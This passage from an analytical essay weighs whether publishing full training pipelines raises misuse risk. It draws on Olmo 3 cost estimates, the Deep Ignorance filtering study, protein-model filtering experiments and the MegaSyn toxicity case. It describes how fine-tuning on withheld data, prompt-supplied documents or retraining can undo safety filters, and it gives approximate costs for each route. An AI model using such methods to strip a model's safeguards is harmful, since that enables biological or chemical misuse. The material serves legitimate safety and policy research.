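Two-thirds of the difference comes from post-training. Only about half of the cluster's hours in those nine days went to runs that led to the released model. During the rest, Ai2 tried other learning rates, evaluated checkpoints and lost at least a day to instability, and some jobs used only part of the cluster. For pretraining, the whole-cluster method overestimates the cost because the first 9.5 days ran on only 512 GPUs. A faithful copy would probably cost between the two estimates, since someone repeating the work can skip Ai2's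 experiments but will still have some breakdowns.

Neither estimate covers all the training behind Olmo 3.1 Think. To make it, Ai2 resumed reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or 112,896 GPU-hours, at a cost of about $226,000. Ettinger and colleagues exclude this extension. Morrison and colleagues list fewer GPU-hours than this for all of the model's reinforcement learning, so they can't have counted the whole extension. Copying this stronger model would therefore cost up to about $3 million.

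### Why a misuser would download instead

Retraining Olmo 3 faithfully produces a model much like Olmo 3, which Ai2 gives away. A misuser who spent $2.4 million on retraining would gain nothing over someone who downloaded the weights. The recipe makes one route several times cheaper, but the cheapest route costs the same as before, so *C′* equals *C*.

The misuser can also download other developers' weights, some of which are stronger. When Ai2 released Olmo 3.1, the difference was small among models of similar size. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for four such models on the same 15 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following and knowledge. The simple averages are 76.4 for Olmo 3.1 Think, 75.1 for Qwen3 32B, 77.6 for a newer Qwen model of the same size, and 73.7 for K2-V2. Olmo 3.1 Think is weaker on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scores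 57.5, about ten points below either Qwen model, and this gap may matter more for misuse than the averages.

By late 2026 much stronger weights were free to download. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that the largest K2 Horizon model scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several evaluations. That was 30 points above its predecessor, which must therefore have scored about 17. The predecessor was presumably K2-V2 or K2 Think V2, a reasoning model released in January 2026 that the European Open Source AI Index's *K2* lists as built on K2-V2.

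Artificial Analysis did not include Olmo 3 in that comparison, and scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. But Olmo 3.1 Think did only slightly better than K2-V2 in Ai2's tests, so it would probably also score far below 47. Xing reports that the K2 Horizon models match or beat strong open models of their size on coding and on agentic tasks, which take a model many steps to complete. If this is right, the largest one fairly represents the best open weights of late 2026. Retraining Olmo 3 would be very expensive and would produce a much weaker model.

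K2 Horizon, whose developer has published its training pipeline, may be close to the open-weight frontier, although fully open models are usually assumed to trail open-weight ones. When Ai2 released Olmo 3, Interconnects called it crucial that fully open models do more than replicate models from 6 to 12 months earlier. If K2 Horizon is close to the frontier, a misuser can no longer count on finding much better weights elsewhere. But its weights are also free, and a faithful retraining would only duplicate them.

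Retraining also becomes more expensive as fully open models improve. Four of the K2 Horizon models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, four times as many as Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on. Pretraining compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a model the size of Olmo 3 32B would need about four times as much compute on that corpus, which would cost roughly $8 million.

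### Where the compute argument is weaker

The argument that compute protects against misuse has four possible exceptions: states and firms can afford to retrain a model, coding agents may supply the necessary skill, smaller models are cheaper to train, and checkpoints let a user skip the most expensive stage of training. The evidence is good for all of these except the claim about agents, which rests on very small-scale tests.

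**States and firms.** IFM trained K2 Horizon as part of the UAE's effort to become a global AI hub, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The French cloud company OVHcloud trained a 7-billion-parameter model on European supercomputers. According to ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*, its chief executive, Octave Klaba, told reporters that "know-how in model training has become widely accessible" and that training had become 20 times cheaper in three years. OVHcloud sells AI services, so his estimate is not neutral, but the company did train the model.

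Neither organisation is a misuser, and both could hire people to design a training run. For a hostile state with a similar budget, a public recipe would save money and time but would not determine whether the project was possible. It could make the project possible for a group that has $3 million but not $17 million, the most that the full development of Olmo 3 would cost at these prices. Even that group would need a reason to train a model instead of using the free weights.

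If a group has enough money but lacks engineers, AI coding agents could do some of the engineering. Morrison and colleagues mention systems in which language models repeatedly revise a training recipe, but only as a possible reason for development compute to rise. The closest evidence is METR's test on the NanoGPT speed run, where agents achieved real improvements at small budgets, but that run fits on one server and takes less than two minutes.

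Training on a thousand GPUs raises problems that such a test doesn't cover. While training OLMo 2 32B, Ai2 found that saving checkpoints from 1,024 processes at once overloaded the network that managed the cluster. Fixing this raised throughput by 30%. A bug in a software library had reduced throughput by roughly another 20%, and Google's engineers helped Ai2 find slow machines and rearrange jobs across the network. The published code now includes some of these fixes, but a cluster with different hardware will have different faults. Current agents may well be able to diagnose many of them. But they can also help a misuser fine-tune downloaded weights, which is much easier, so better agents do not by themselves make retraining more attractive than fine-tuning.

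**Smaller models.** The 7-billion-parameter Think version of Olmo 3 took 256,559 H100-hours, or about $513,000. Individuals can afford to train much smaller models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five fully open base models released in November 2026. The smallest, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day to pretrain on one server with eight Nvidia B300s, which are newer and faster than H100s. The largest, with 2.7 billion, takes about a week on 16 such servers. At an assumed $6 per B300-hour, three times the H100 rate used above, these runs would cost about $1,200 and $129,000.

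The savings come with a loss of ability. On Ai2's own tests for base models, the smallest Olmicro averages 27.4 and the largest 56.5. Averaging what appear to be the same five groups of tests gives 60.5 for the smaller Olmo 3 base model and 68.3 for the larger. General-purpose models of this size are also easy to download. SmolLM3 3B, about as large as the biggest Olmicro, averages 56.7. Low training costs therefore matter mainly to someone planning a specialised misuse that no available weights serve.

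Pretraining accounts for 86% of the hours on the 32-billion-parameter Think path, and a user who starts from a later checkpoint skips it. Figures from Morrison and colleagues give the cost of finishing the model from each checkpoint.

| Starting point | H100-hours remaining | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,217,000 | $2.43 million |
| End of pretraining | 167,000 | $334,000 |
| End of mid-training | 138,000 | $276,000 |
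| Finished base model | 115,000 | $229,000 |
| End of supervised fine-tuning | 97,000 | $193,000 |

Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 Think by resuming from a checkpoint, so the method works in practice. Ai2 also encourages users to add their own specialised data during mid-training, and a misuser could do the same with hazardous documents. Starting from the end of pretraining would cost only about $105,000 more than starting from the finished base model, even if the misuser repeated all of Ai2's later stages.

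Only part of this saving depends on a full pipeline release. Some open-weight developers also publish a base model, though Alibaba did not for Qwen3 32B, and anyone can train a finished model further on new documents. An earlier checkpoint helps a misuser only if the model learns new material better earlier in training. The filters Ai2 describes in its announcement remove duplicates and low-quality text, not hazardous subjects, so a misuser of Olmo 3 has no hazardous-subject filter to undo. The savings from checkpoints and a published recipe would matter more if a developer had deliberately left a dangerous subject out of the training data and fine-tuning could not easily add it back.

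## Deep Ignorance: when the safeguard lies in the training data

For language models, releasing the rest of the pipeline could add the most risk when the developer relied on filtering the pretraining data as a safeguard. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so a misuser needs the text the developer removed, and a full pipeline release might include it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) publicly tested such a filter in *Deep Ignorance*. They work at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. Several companies, including OpenAI, had already said that they filter training data for safety. But EleutherAI notes in a blog post about the paper, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, that none had described its method, how much text it removed or what effect this had.

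### One model, trained with and without the text

The researchers used a harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge, which let them publish most of their work. The stand-in is biology that borders on biothreats, such as dual-use virology. WMDP-Bio tests this knowledge with 1,273 multiple-choice questions. The test's makers also collected 24,453 papers that contain such knowledge from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and wrote the questions from some of them.

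The filter has two stages:

1. A program checks every document against a list of 6,178 technical terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. About 91% of documents pass.
2. A small language model, trained to recognise the proxy material, reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove.

Running both stages over the whole corpus took 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

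O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from DCLM, a public web corpus, and the last 50 billion from a mid-training mix with more science in it. They trained one model on the unfiltered text. For the "strong filter" model, they skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document that the term list flagged, about 35 million documents or 8.4% of the pretraining set. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same in pretraining but used both filtering stages in mid-training. All the models had the same design and number of training tokens, so any difference between them should come from the data.

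Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and three other models could answer 405 of its questions from the answer choices alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately instead of comparing the options.

| Model | Proxy biology, multiple choice | Proxy biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
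|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Filtering removed most of the unfiltered model's knowledge of the subject and did little harm elsewhere. But that knowledge was limited to begin with. The researchers stopped training at 550 billion tokens because the unfiltered model had by then passed 50% on the full test, and they note that other open models of similar size do better. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 64.6% on the same reduced set of multiple-choice questions.

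### How much further training the filter withstands

To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the proxy papers themselves. They went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. EleutherAI reports that all the models improved, but that the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Before any tampering, circuit breaking suppressed the proxy knowledge about as well as filtering did. But it failed after a small amount of fine-tuning on the proxy papers, and even after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, from which the filtered models learned no proxy biology. They report that filtering outperformed earlier post-training methods by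 more than a factor of ten.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at AISI, cite *Deep Ignorance* as showing that recovering the lost performance takes up to 305 million tokens. But that was the length of the longest attack in the original experiments, and the filtered models had still not caught up by the end of it. Full recovery with the same papers and settings would take more tokens, and nobody has reported how many more.

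Others have overstated the result in the opposite direction. In a press release, the University of Oxford (2025) quoted Stephen Casper, a lead author, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." Deep Ignorance is more cautious. It says that 300 million tokens is not very large in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can easily run a few thousand more. EleutherAI calls the property resistance rather than robustness, and hopes it will be enough against people who are short of data.

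Even the resistance is in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the filtered model learned more slowly because of technical features of its weights that are unrelated to the information left out of its training data. Its experiments on the released models ran for 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original attack, so they don't show what would happen in a longer attack. If the paper is right, fine-tuning a filtered model is easier than it seemed, and a misuser has even less reason to retrain one.

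### What filtering doesn't prevent

A filtered model can still use hazardous text that somebody puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of the proxy papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it. Circuit breaking helped when the abstract was supplied, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. The person must first have the right document, and the researchers add that someone who can find it may not gain much from having a model read it.

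Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from another group, one of them trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples. They suggest that explaining a laboratory technique requires particular facts that appear in few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help almost anywhere. This hypothesis fits their results. The limited reach of filtering also limits the added risk from pipeline releases, since an unfiltered corpus can only help a misuser where filtering works.

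### Filtering at larger scale

A model with 6.9 billion parameters is small, and a developer deciding whether to rely on filtering needs to know how it performs on larger ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational web pages. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving neighbouring knowledge such as biology.

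Rathi and Radford's main idea was to filter tokens instead of whole documents. Radford had seen the reason for this in GPT-2, which he helped create. The model picked up some basic French from occasional scraps of it in English training documents. Similarly, a mostly harmless article can contain two dangerous sentences, and filtering by document means either losing the whole article or training on those sentences. Rathi and Radford either hid the medical tokens from the model or let it read them without learning to predict them.

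They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with compute *C* predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with *C*/30, the slowdown is 30. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was roughly 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for hiding individual tokens. Both numbers grew with model size, because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones as they got bigger. The larger number looks less certain. The models span about two orders of magnitude in compute, so it appears to rest partly on extending the trend below the smallest model.

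The slowdown of 7,000 measures how little the model knows on release, not how quickly it can learn, so it does not mean that a misuser has to spend 7,000 times as much. Rathi and Radford tested learning speed separately by fine-tuning models on medical papers until each matched the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method, which tries to erase a subject after training. Undoing the strictest token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method. The advantage of document filtering was therefore much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two studies used different subjects, measures and comparison methods.

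Larger models also needed fewer fine-tuning tokens, relative to their pretraining compute, to learn subjects that the developer had withheld. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein models. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples that a filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. They could not test this, and nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on a model near the frontier.

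Developers may be able to improve on filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on a filtered corpus while repeatedly pushing its weights away from predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning this model to match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical papers took more than 20 times as many tokens as fine-tuning a model trained with filtering alone.

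Such progress would make the weights safer, but releasing the pipeline could then add more risk, because retraining without the safeguard might become the cheapest way around it.

### The price of putting the knowledge back

The *Deep Ignorance* models are useful for estimating how close this is, because their costs are public and the subject is harmless. A common rule puts the arithmetic needed for training at six operations per parameter per token. For one of these models, that comes to:

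6 × 6.86 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion such operations a second. Maiwald and colleagues assume that real training runs achieve 34% of that and that an H100 costs $4 an hour. On those assumptions, retraining the model once without the filter would take about 19,000 H100-hours and cost about $75,000. O'Brien and colleagues report 15,632 hours for one of their runs, which would cost about $63,000 at the same price. At the $2 an hour used above for Olmo 3, both costs would halve.

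Fine-tuning costs almost nothing by comparison. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the number used in the training run. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack takes about 10 hours on an H200, a newer Nvidia processor, and costs $50 at $5 an hour. They assume the misuser already has a suitable dataset and the skill to fine-tune a model.

O'Brien and colleagues think the dataset may be the main obstacle. They cite WMDP, whose datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000.

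| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One fine-tuning run on 305 million tokens | $50 |
| One full retraining without the filter | $63,000–75,000 |
| The WMDP datasets and benchmark | More than $200,000 |

Data is the most expensive item in the table, at about 4,000 times the price of the fine-tuning run that uses it. The compute objection suggests the opposite. For this route to a harmful model, computing power is practically free, but collecting the right text takes money and expert knowledge.

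The $200,000 is a loose guide to what a misuser would pay. It covers other subjects, including cybersecurity, and the test questions, which a misuser might not need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuning dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The biology papers all came from PubMed, so the expense was in knowing which ones to choose. Rathi and Radford, like O'Brien and colleagues, had language models label some of their text, so expert sorting has probably become cheaper. But the proxy papers are harmless, and a dataset on a real weapon might be much harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

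Retraining has one advantage over fine-tuning, which is that nobody has to find the relevant documents. The model learns from them along with the hundreds of millions of others in the unfiltered corpus. Someone who had the corpus and recipe but no fine-tuning dataset could pay $75,000 for retraining instead of perhaps $200,000 for expert sorting. In theory, then, releasing the pipeline could make *C′* lower than *C* in this case.

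Retraining's cost advantage disappears quickly as models grow. A full run costs less than $200,000 only if it uses at most about 2.7 times the compute of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Even at $2 an hour, retraining the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 costs about $513,000, and retraining the 32-billion version costs millions. If the dataset costs only $50,000, retraining costs more even for the *Deep Ignorance* models. Retraining can therefore be the cheaper way to restore a filtered subject only in small models, which also contain the least knowledge of it. A misuser who spent $75,000 would get a model that answers 43% of the proxy questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers 65% correctly and is free to download.

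EleutherAI also publishes the unfiltered model, so nobody has to retrain the filtered one to get an unfiltered version. Its description of the release on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lists one model trained on unfiltered data and 17 with filters or other safeguards. Releasing the data and code for these particular models added essentially no risk.

The assessment would change if every strong open model came from a well-filtered corpus. A misuser could not then download an unfiltered model of similar ability, and would have to either find the data or pay for a frontier-scale run. That is not the case now, since the open models that O'Brien and colleagues tested for comparison, from Meta, Google and Ai2, all beat the team's own unfiltered model on the reduced multiple-choice test. Older unfiltered weights will also remain available, though they will matter less as newer models surpass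 them.

### Withholding the removed documents

These prices suggest that the most sensitive part of a filtered model's pipeline is the collection of documents that the filter removed, rather than the recipe or the training code. Retraining on the whole corpus takes a great deal of compute, but a small, well-sorted collection on one hazardous subject would spare a misuser the most expensive item in the table. The misuser could also put the documents in a model's prompt, or simply read them.

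O'Brien and colleagues published their models, their filtering and evaluation code, and the mixes of text they trained on. "In an abundance of caution", they withheld the documents the filter removed, and they blacked out passages about biothreats in the prompts printed in the paper. They considered the release low-risk because the knowledge involved was a proxy for dangerous knowledge and the models were weaker than others already available.

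Withholding the removed documents does not seem to be much of a barrier here, because they came from corpora that anyone can download. If the filter is also public, anyone can in principle run it on those corpora and recover the documents, so the developer withholds only the convenience of a ready-made collection. The filter was also designed to run with little compute, which helps developers but means that the compute needed to rebuild the collection is not a barrier either.

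Withholding the hazardous collection still helps somewhat, because many people who would open a folder labelled as dangerous would not do the work of recreating it, and some would not know how. It also means the developer does not distribute the material itself. But it gives no protection against a competent and determined group, which is the kind most likely to have a use for it.

The collection would also have been less useful to a misuser than it sounds. In the researchers' tests, the term list caught 98% of proxy documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. A more selective version of the filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, while the term list removed 8.4%. Most of the 35 million withheld documents are therefore probably ordinary biology and medicine. A precise filter for a real hazard would need more protection than this one, because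 it would remove less harmless text and its rejects would be more valuable to a misuser.

For withholding to work against a real hazard, a developer has to keep back more than the documents its filter rejected. It could publish only the filtered corpus and keep the original private, or describe the filter in general terms and show the details only to vetted reviewers. Either way, the source pages stay on the web, where a misuser could still look for them, and other public corpora may contain them too. Publishing only the filtered corpus therefore doesn't make the knowledge unavailable, but it avoids making it easier to find, which is what matters for added risk.

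### Why safety researchers want open corpora

Closing the corpus would hinder research on filtering, because much of the evidence for filtering comes from public data. O'Brien and colleagues trained on DCLM, and Rathi and Radford on FineWeb-Edu. To measure a filter's effect, researchers need to train the same model with and without the text it removes, so they need access to that text. A company's finished weights would not have been enough, because the researchers would have had nothing to compare them with.

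EleutherAI argues that nobody had answered such a simple question earlier because of secrecy. Universities and nonprofits could rarely afford to pretrain models, and the companies that could afford it had commercial reasons not to reveal their data and feared copyright lawsuits. The *Deep Ignorance* pretraining runs were run under a compute contract worth $476,000. A group that wants to study filtering without spending that much can now start from the published models and their intermediate checkpoints.

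Outsiders have also used the release to look for faults, as EleutherAI had asked. The UK AI Security Institute counts widespread red teaming, or deliberate attempts to break a system, among the benefits of open-weight models. Rosati and colleagues could challenge the main result because both the filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart were available. They needed only the weights, but the comparison was informative because the two models differed in a known way. If a company had made the same claim about a private filter, outsiders could not have checked it, and other developers might have relied on a safeguard that was weaker than it looked.

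I find this a strong argument for open corpora in general, though it does not require anyone to publish the most dangerous text. All of this research used proxies, which were good enough to reveal the main strengths and weaknesses of filtering. Researchers can study the method on medicine or harmless virology, where the full corpus can stay open, and a developer can then apply it to a real hazard without publishing what it removed. Researchers can't learn this way whether the filter for the real hazard works, because that depends on the documents it missed. Someone would still have to check those under restricted access.

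## Protein, genome and toxicity models: small models trained on public data

The argument that the need for computing power limits misusers is weakest for specialised scientific models. Retraining the larger Olmo 3 model costs about $2.4 million, largely because it has 32 billion parameters and was trained on trillions of tokens. Models for chemistry and biology can be far smaller and are often trained on databases anyone can download. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* defines biological AI models as those trained on large amounts of biological data other than natural language, such as genetic sequences, protein structures or images. Developers typically publish the weights of such models, according to Maiwald and colleagues.

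If a misuser can easily afford the computing, the remaining barriers are data, skill and the laboratory work needed to turn a model's output into something physical. Releasing the pipeline can provide the data and some of the skill, but it can't replace the laboratory work.

### A drug-design program turned around

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. The company's MegaSyn software proposes new molecules and scores their promise as drugs. It normally avoids toxic molecules, but for the talk the researchers set it to search for them. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, using open-source data. The candidates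 included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the software predicted to be more toxic than a known nerve agent.

Fabio Urbina and three co-authors described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. MegaSyn is a commercial product, so outsiders could not simply download it. But Urbina told The Verge, in an interview excerpted by Slashdot, that replicating the work would be "fairly easy" for someone who could code and build machine-learning models, though it took some expertise. Free generative models and public toxicity datasets, he said, were both easy to find. In *A different shade of grey*, a sceptical reply to the paper, von Csefalvay (2022) put the computing cost at about $100.

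Training these models takes so little compute that no published recipe could save a misuser a meaningful amount of it. Publishing MegaSyn's code would have saved a competent chemist some programming, and might have enabled misuse by someone who could run a program but not write one. The data was already public. As with GPT-2, other people's releases had supplied most of what a misuser would need before the developer decided what to release.

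The researchers withheld operational detail, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design. They also chose not to narrow down the list of molecules, and they made none of them. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, a 2022 press release from King's College London, a co-author's university, reports that they recommended letting the public use such models only through an online interface, with code and data available on request. They also suggested waiting lists, so that developers could check people's credentials before sharing models, data or code that could readily be misused.

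Critics replied that a predicted molecule is a long way from a weapon. Von Csefalvay accepted that the software could do what the paper described, which he said anyone in the field already knew, but argued that no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was feasible or affordable to make. He said many promising drug candidates had failed for that reason. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* lists other obstacles familiar from drug development, including stability, raw materials and manufacturing capacity. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly found that things that seemed possible in theory were impossible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University answered that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up the process.

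The critics have the stronger argument about the 2022 study. Nobody tested the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the 40,000 are as toxic as the software predicted, or toxic at all. The study showed that redirecting a drug-design program takes little effort, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets it the same way. If laboratory chemistry is the main obstacle, publishing the program's training pipeline does not reduce it.

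That obstacle may be shrinking. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban, set up a working group on AI that has since delivered its report. In slides about the findings, the OPCW (2026) says AI is reshaping core areas of the chemistry that the ban covers, and warns that automated laboratories may alter "traditional indicators", presumably the signs that inspectors look for. The slides give no estimate of how much easier the laboratory work has become.

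### Leaving viruses out

Some developers of biological models have tried to limit misuse by filtering their training data, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with a language model. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA sequences, and its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open is a protein model, and its developers excluded a large set of viral proteins. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the developers' findings that, with these data excluded, ESM3-open did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses and Evo 2 performed poorly at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function.

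These tests show what the filtered models could not do when they were released. In 2025, James Black and colleagues found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on data excluded from its training improved some abilities its developers had tried to limit. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody can tell how much of the lost ability this fine-tuning restores without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. They set out to measure this by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model.

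### The protein-model experiment

Maiwald and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the University of Oxford and several other institutions, published their results in October 2026. They used the design of ESM-2, Meta's widely used family of protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The training program hides some letters, and the model learns to predict them from the rest.

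The researchers trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The training data came from UniRef50, a public database of nearly 50 million protein sequences, each representing a cluster of similar ones. They made four filtered versions of this data, with each broader filter also removing everything the narrower ones did.

| Filter | What the researchers removed | Sequences removed | Share of the corpus |
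|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

They trained every model size on the full database and on all four filtered versions, except that they left out tiers 2 and 3 for the 3-billion-parameter model because of the expense. Each of the 23 resulting models was trained on about 315 billion tokens, where a token is roughly one amino acid.

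The team then tested the models in three ways. The simplest test was the training task itself, guessing hidden letters in proteins the models had not seen. In the second, the models had to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. In the third, the models had to predict which distant parts of the chain touch each other once the protein folds.

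Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins but barely affected it on others. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered version's score for ranking viral mutations rose by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The tier-1 version's score rose by only 0.071, so filtering removed nearly two-thirds of the gain from scale. On non-viral proteins, the two versions improved by 0.232 and 0.231. The folding test showed a smaller loss for viral proteins, 2.8 percentage points at the largest size, and a gain of 0.6 points for the others.

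As in Rathi and Radford's language models, the effect grew with model size. For ranking mutations, it was statistically significant only in models with at least 650 million parameters. This is a point in favour of filtering, since the larger models are the main concern.

The averages hide large differences between virus families. A single family accounted for about 77.5% of the largest tier-1 model's decline in guessing hidden letters. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the model had become worse at ranking mutations. The unfiltered model had been unusually good at this family, and in general filtering did the most damage on the families where the unfiltered model had performed best. On several other families, ESM-2 was so weak to begin with that filtering had little to remove, so those results reflect that weakness more than how well filtering works.

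Broader filters worked better, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many sequences as tier 3 and had about 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by removing about 0.1 per cent of the corpus, though the advantage of broader filters grew with model size.

### What it costs to undo the filter

To test tamper resistance, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that tier 1 had removed. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Since they tested the models only at intervals, each result is a range.

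Recovering the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to guess hidden letters cost the most. It took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, which costs $47 to $79 at the researchers' assumed price of $4 an hour. Recovering the ability to rank mutations cost less. The model became slightly worse at non-viral proteins in the process, but this would matter little to someone who wanted to misuse it for work on viruses.

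Their assumptions also give the price of training such a model from nothing. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives, for the largest model:

6 × 3 billion parameters × 315 billion tokens ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

At the H100 speed and price the researchers assume, this would take about 4,700 hours and cost roughly $19,000. The table shows the same conversion for the other sizes the researchers describe in enough detail.

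| Parameters | Full pretraining | Recovering letter-guessing | Recovering mutation ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | About $900 | $1–1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | About $4,100 | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | About $19,000 | $47–79 | $16–23 |

Retraining the largest model without its filter would thus cost at least 240 times as much as fine-tuning the filtered one. But the retraining cost of $19,000 is less than a hundredth of the cost of retraining Olmo 3 32B. A small company, a university group or a determined individual with savings could pay it. The premise of the compute objection, that misusers cannot afford a full training run, is false for models of this size.

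Its conclusion mostly holds, because retraining is still not the cheapest route. Meta's ESM-2 weights are free to download, and Meta did not filter viruses out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues found that Meta's models ranked mutations slightly better than their own unfiltered models at every size. For a misuser who wants what ESM-2 can do, *C* is already close to zero, and a published pipeline can't reduce it much further.

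The $79 figure matters for filtered releases like Evo 2 and ESM3-open if no unfiltered model of similar ability is available. The study doesn't establish the cost for those models, which differ in design from ESM-2. But if they behave like ESM-2, someone seeking to misuse them would fine-tune the released weights and have no reason to repeat the pretraining. The rest of the pipeline would help mainly by providing working code to someone who would struggle to write it.

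Fine-tuning was about equally cheap in *Deep Ignorance*, where the main expense was the data. Biologists have spent decades depositing sequences in protein databases and labelling each by organism, so the sorting that would cost a misuser tens of thousands of dollars for text is free for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate for this reason, and they caution that other kinds of model and data may be different.

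The safeguard could be worth more in larger models. The compute needed for recovery rose steeply with size, and the researchers think it could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, recovery took at most about 0.4% of the compute used for pretraining. If that share stayed the same, undoing the filter would cost a misuser $10,000 only once the developer had spent $2.5 million on pretraining. The share grew with size on the letter-guessing task, so the pretraining budget required might be lower, but five models from one family are a weak basis for extrapolation.

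### How far the results reach

The researchers tested one architecture and trained each model once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the differences between sizes. They stopped at 150,000 training steps, whereas Meta had used 500,000. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening at that point, which suggests that fully trained models would lose more from filtering. ESM-2 is also relatively poor at viral tasks for a protein model, and a stronger model might lose more, or need more fine-tuning to recover.

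Other limits of the study suggest that the protection is weaker than its results indicate. The researchers tried only ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, and attacks that need less compute may exist. Some protein models look up related sequences when they make a prediction, so a user could give them viral sequences without further training, just as the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a document placed in the prompt.

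The most important limit is that the tests, guessing hidden letters and ranking mutations, are proxies. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects scores on these tests with the ability to cause harm. Recovering a model's scores for $79 does not produce a weapon, because anyone who wanted to misuse its predictions would still need to know what to ask, how to judge the answers and how to carry out demanding laboratory work. The study did not estimate what any of this would cost.

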